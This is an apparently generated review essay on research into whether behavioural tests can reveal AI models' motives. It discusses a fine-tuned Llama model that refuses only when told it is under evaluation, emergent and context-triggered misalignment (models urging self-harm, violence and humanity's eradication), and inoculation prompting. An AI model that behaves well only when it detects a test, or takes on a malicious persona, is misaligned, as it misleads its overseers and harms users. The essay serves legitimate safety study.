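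An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a task the model tends to prefer, and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it favoured whichever side led to the preferred task, whereas its pretrained base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how complete the persona account is.

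They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that don't belong to any persona. Their impression is that the account remained as good a guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training, but they offer no measurements. The account is also hard to refute, because when a model makes mistakes that no person would make, they suggest that it is simulating a human-like character badly.

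### A theorem about finite tests

Santos-Grueiro argues that even ideal behavioural tests may leave a model's motives undetermined. His theorem has three premises.

1. The examiner sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses about the model include some on which its behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree about every tested interaction and disagree about others.

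So no way of reading the test results can distinguish the two hypotheses. The third premise alone implies this, whether or not either hypothesis involves signs of testing. The theorem is therefore correct but unsurprising, and the important question is how well its premises describe real models.

The first premise is plainly true, but we can still learn a lot from a finite test. Suppose an examiner draws 3,000 questions at random from those that real users ask, and the model handles all of them well. A model that failed on 0.1 per cent or more of real questions would get through all 3,000 at most about one time in twenty. So the examiner can be fairly confident, without knowing anything about the model's motives, that it fails less often than that. But if the model answers ten million questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures a day.

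This reasoning breaks down if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, which is why the second premise matters. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how large the difference can be. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test or in real use, with the two equally likely. I is zero if the observations reveal nothing about this. Let V be the largest possible gap between the probabilities of an action, or a set of actions, in the two situations. Then

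V ≤ √(2I)

For example, if the model's observations let it tell tests from real use correctly 60 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, I is about 0.020 and V can be at most 0.20. A model that took some action whenever its observations pointed to real use would take it in 40 per cent of tests and 60 per cent of real cases, the largest possible gap. If tests were indistinguishable from real use, V would be zero. Tests should therefore be realistic in the tasks they cover as well as in appearance, because I depends on everything the model can observe. A small V gives little reassurance, however, when one rare action would be disastrous.

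He illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time outside them. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous short cut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. Outside the tests, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent. He wrote both agents, so this demonstrates the logic but doesn't show how often training produces the second kind.

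### The reply from induction

The same difficulty applies to every conclusion drawn from finite evidence. All measurements of gravity so far are consistent with a law under which gravity will change tomorrow. Physicists ignore that law because they consider it extremely improbable.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and test results D,

P(H₁|D)/P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁)/P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁)/P(H₂)]

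If both hypotheses predict the results equally well, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, and the test doesn't change their odds. The dispute is therefore about how probable each hypothesis was before the test. Proposed sources of those prior probabilities include parameter volume and the characters learned in pretraining.

Santos-Grueiro built a model that behaves well only in tests, to answer the anticipated objection that training favours simple solutions and would rarely produce one. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when it announced deployment. It chose the right label for every new question.

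This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model when the training examples require it. The experiment doesn't address the objection, which concerned training in which nothing rewards the difference. The switch also usually failed when the system prompt was reworded. Across 2,880 such trials, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent. It gave no valid label in two thirds of the trials, and in the rest it chose "refuse" 959 times and "comply" once. It had learned to react to particular wording and had no general ability to recognise a test.

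The better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model on something narrow and then looked at what else had changed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with bad medical advice, with reinforcement learning that rewards cheating, and even with data that look harmless.

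According to the persona account, someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than an ordinary programmer, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. Domingues and colleagues list other explanations, based on the intent implied by the data or on properties of the training process. They say researchers have supported each one with different models and data, so the existing results aren't enough to choose between them.

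They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, using the same settings so the results would be comparable. They tested each model before and after on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice shows nothing new by giving more of it. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the effect came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general or the wording of the test.

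Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so an examiner couldn't have told from the rate alone whether a model had become deceptive or abusive. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation may be chance differences between runs.

These experiments show the danger of measuring only the behaviour that training targets. They don't show that a forecaster needs the parameters, because a few questions on other subjects are enough to reveal the wider change in behaviour after training. Nobody in these studies tried to predict that change from a full record of the original model's behaviour.

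### Misbehaviour that appears only in the right context

The standard questions can also miss the change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the standard questions, first without a system prompt and then with one telling them to format their answers as Python strings.

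| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave them 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

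Training on good examples afterwards didn't reliably remove the problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, and then on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data.

This supports Santos-Grueiro's second premise better than his own experiment does. The training data never mentioned tests or instructed the models to behave differently in them, yet ordinary fine-tuning made their behaviour depend on context. However, the cue was resemblance to the bad training data, and there is no sign that the models recognised the standard questions as a test. The limitation is in the behavioural data that examiners usually collect. Someone who knew what the training data looked like could have found the misbehaviour from outputs alone by writing prompts that resembled it.

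### The same answers under a different instruction

In inoculation prompting, a developer leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for their unwanted feature, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered general questions in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

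The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating for reward, and on eccentric tastes in art and music, and all three datasets led to broad misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in each case, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that described the code as subtly faulty also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention faults did not.

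A forecaster who knew every training answer but not the instructions would have predicted the same result with and without inoculation. Tan and colleagues started from the same model each time and changed only its inputs, so their experiments show how much depends on the training context, but not that hidden parameters matter.

Marks and colleagues argue that the instruction changes what an answer implies about the Assistant. Insecure code is evidence of malice unless someone asked for it, in which case it is evidence of obedience. Tan and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, in which the instruction makes the answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. Less surprising answers have a smaller prediction gap in the formula for a gradient step. If the model would start its answer in Spanish with probability 0.01, the gap for the first word is 0.99. An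 instruction that raises that probability to 0.95 reduces the gap to 0.05.

The three-parameter network can represent both parts of this process. Task 1 is a question without the instruction, task 2 is the same question with it, and answer 2 shows the unwanted habit. Without inoculation, the developer trains the network on task 1 until it answers 2, so the habit appears by default. With inoculation, the developer trains it only on task 2, and the answer to task 1 changes only as a side effect. In every row below, the answer to task 1 is 1 before training.

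| Setting (a, b, c) | Answer with the instruction, before training | Answer without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.07 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 1 | 1.86 |
| (1, 1, 1.9) | 1.9 | 1.04 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.95) | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| (0.5, 2, 3.8) | 1.9 | 1.05 |

In the first three rows, the instruction has no effect before training, and the side effects vary as widely as in the earlier examples. In the last three, the instruction already produces most of the habit, so little training is needed and the side effect is small whatever the parameters are. An examiner can tell which group a network belongs to by asking the question with and without the instruction before training. This behavioural measurement is enough for a useful forecast, even though it leaves the kernel unknown.

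Language models seem to follow the same pattern. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and co-workers that instructions which elicit a trait more strongly before training also tend to work better as inoculation. It reports that common instructions often fail to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the original model refuses. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous and wicked adviser.

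### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behaviour in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers with three datasets, including harmless prompts with the same form as the inoculation instruction and prompts that meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

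Triggers with the opposite meaning are hard to explain under the persona account. If the model had given the bad answers only because it was instructed to, they should have taught it nothing about its character, and a request for secure code should be safe. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which particular cues bring out. That fits the results, but it makes the account less useful for prediction unless we can also identify which cues will bring out a persona.

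Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which cues bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, with the evil-assistant instruction on every example. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1 per cent with the evil-assistant instruction back in place. Some of that increase may be obedience to an instruction that asks for malice, so the more telling result is that less direct prompts, such as ones about risky advice or unusual tips, also raised the rate.

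For each system prompt, they compared the model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on the training examples. They also compared the prompt with the inoculation instruction, using a separate model that measures similarity of meaning. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back. The second behaviour is writing in capitals, which they suppressed in the same way.

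| Behaviour and model | Similarity of internal activity | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues chose the network layer that gave the highest correlation, an advantage the text measure didn't have. They also don't claim that similar activity causes the behaviour to return. Still, the gap between the two measures is large, especially for capitals, where similarity of meaning was no help.

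However, the comparison is between internal activity and the wording of prompts, not behaviour. An examiner with a list of suspicious prompts can run each one and read the answers, which is how Kwon and colleagues measured the strength of the triggers. Internal activity would be more useful for searching a list too long to test in full, or for finding prompts whose effect is too rare to show up in a few dozen answers. In both cases, the examiner would need access to the model's internals and would still have to think of the prompts.
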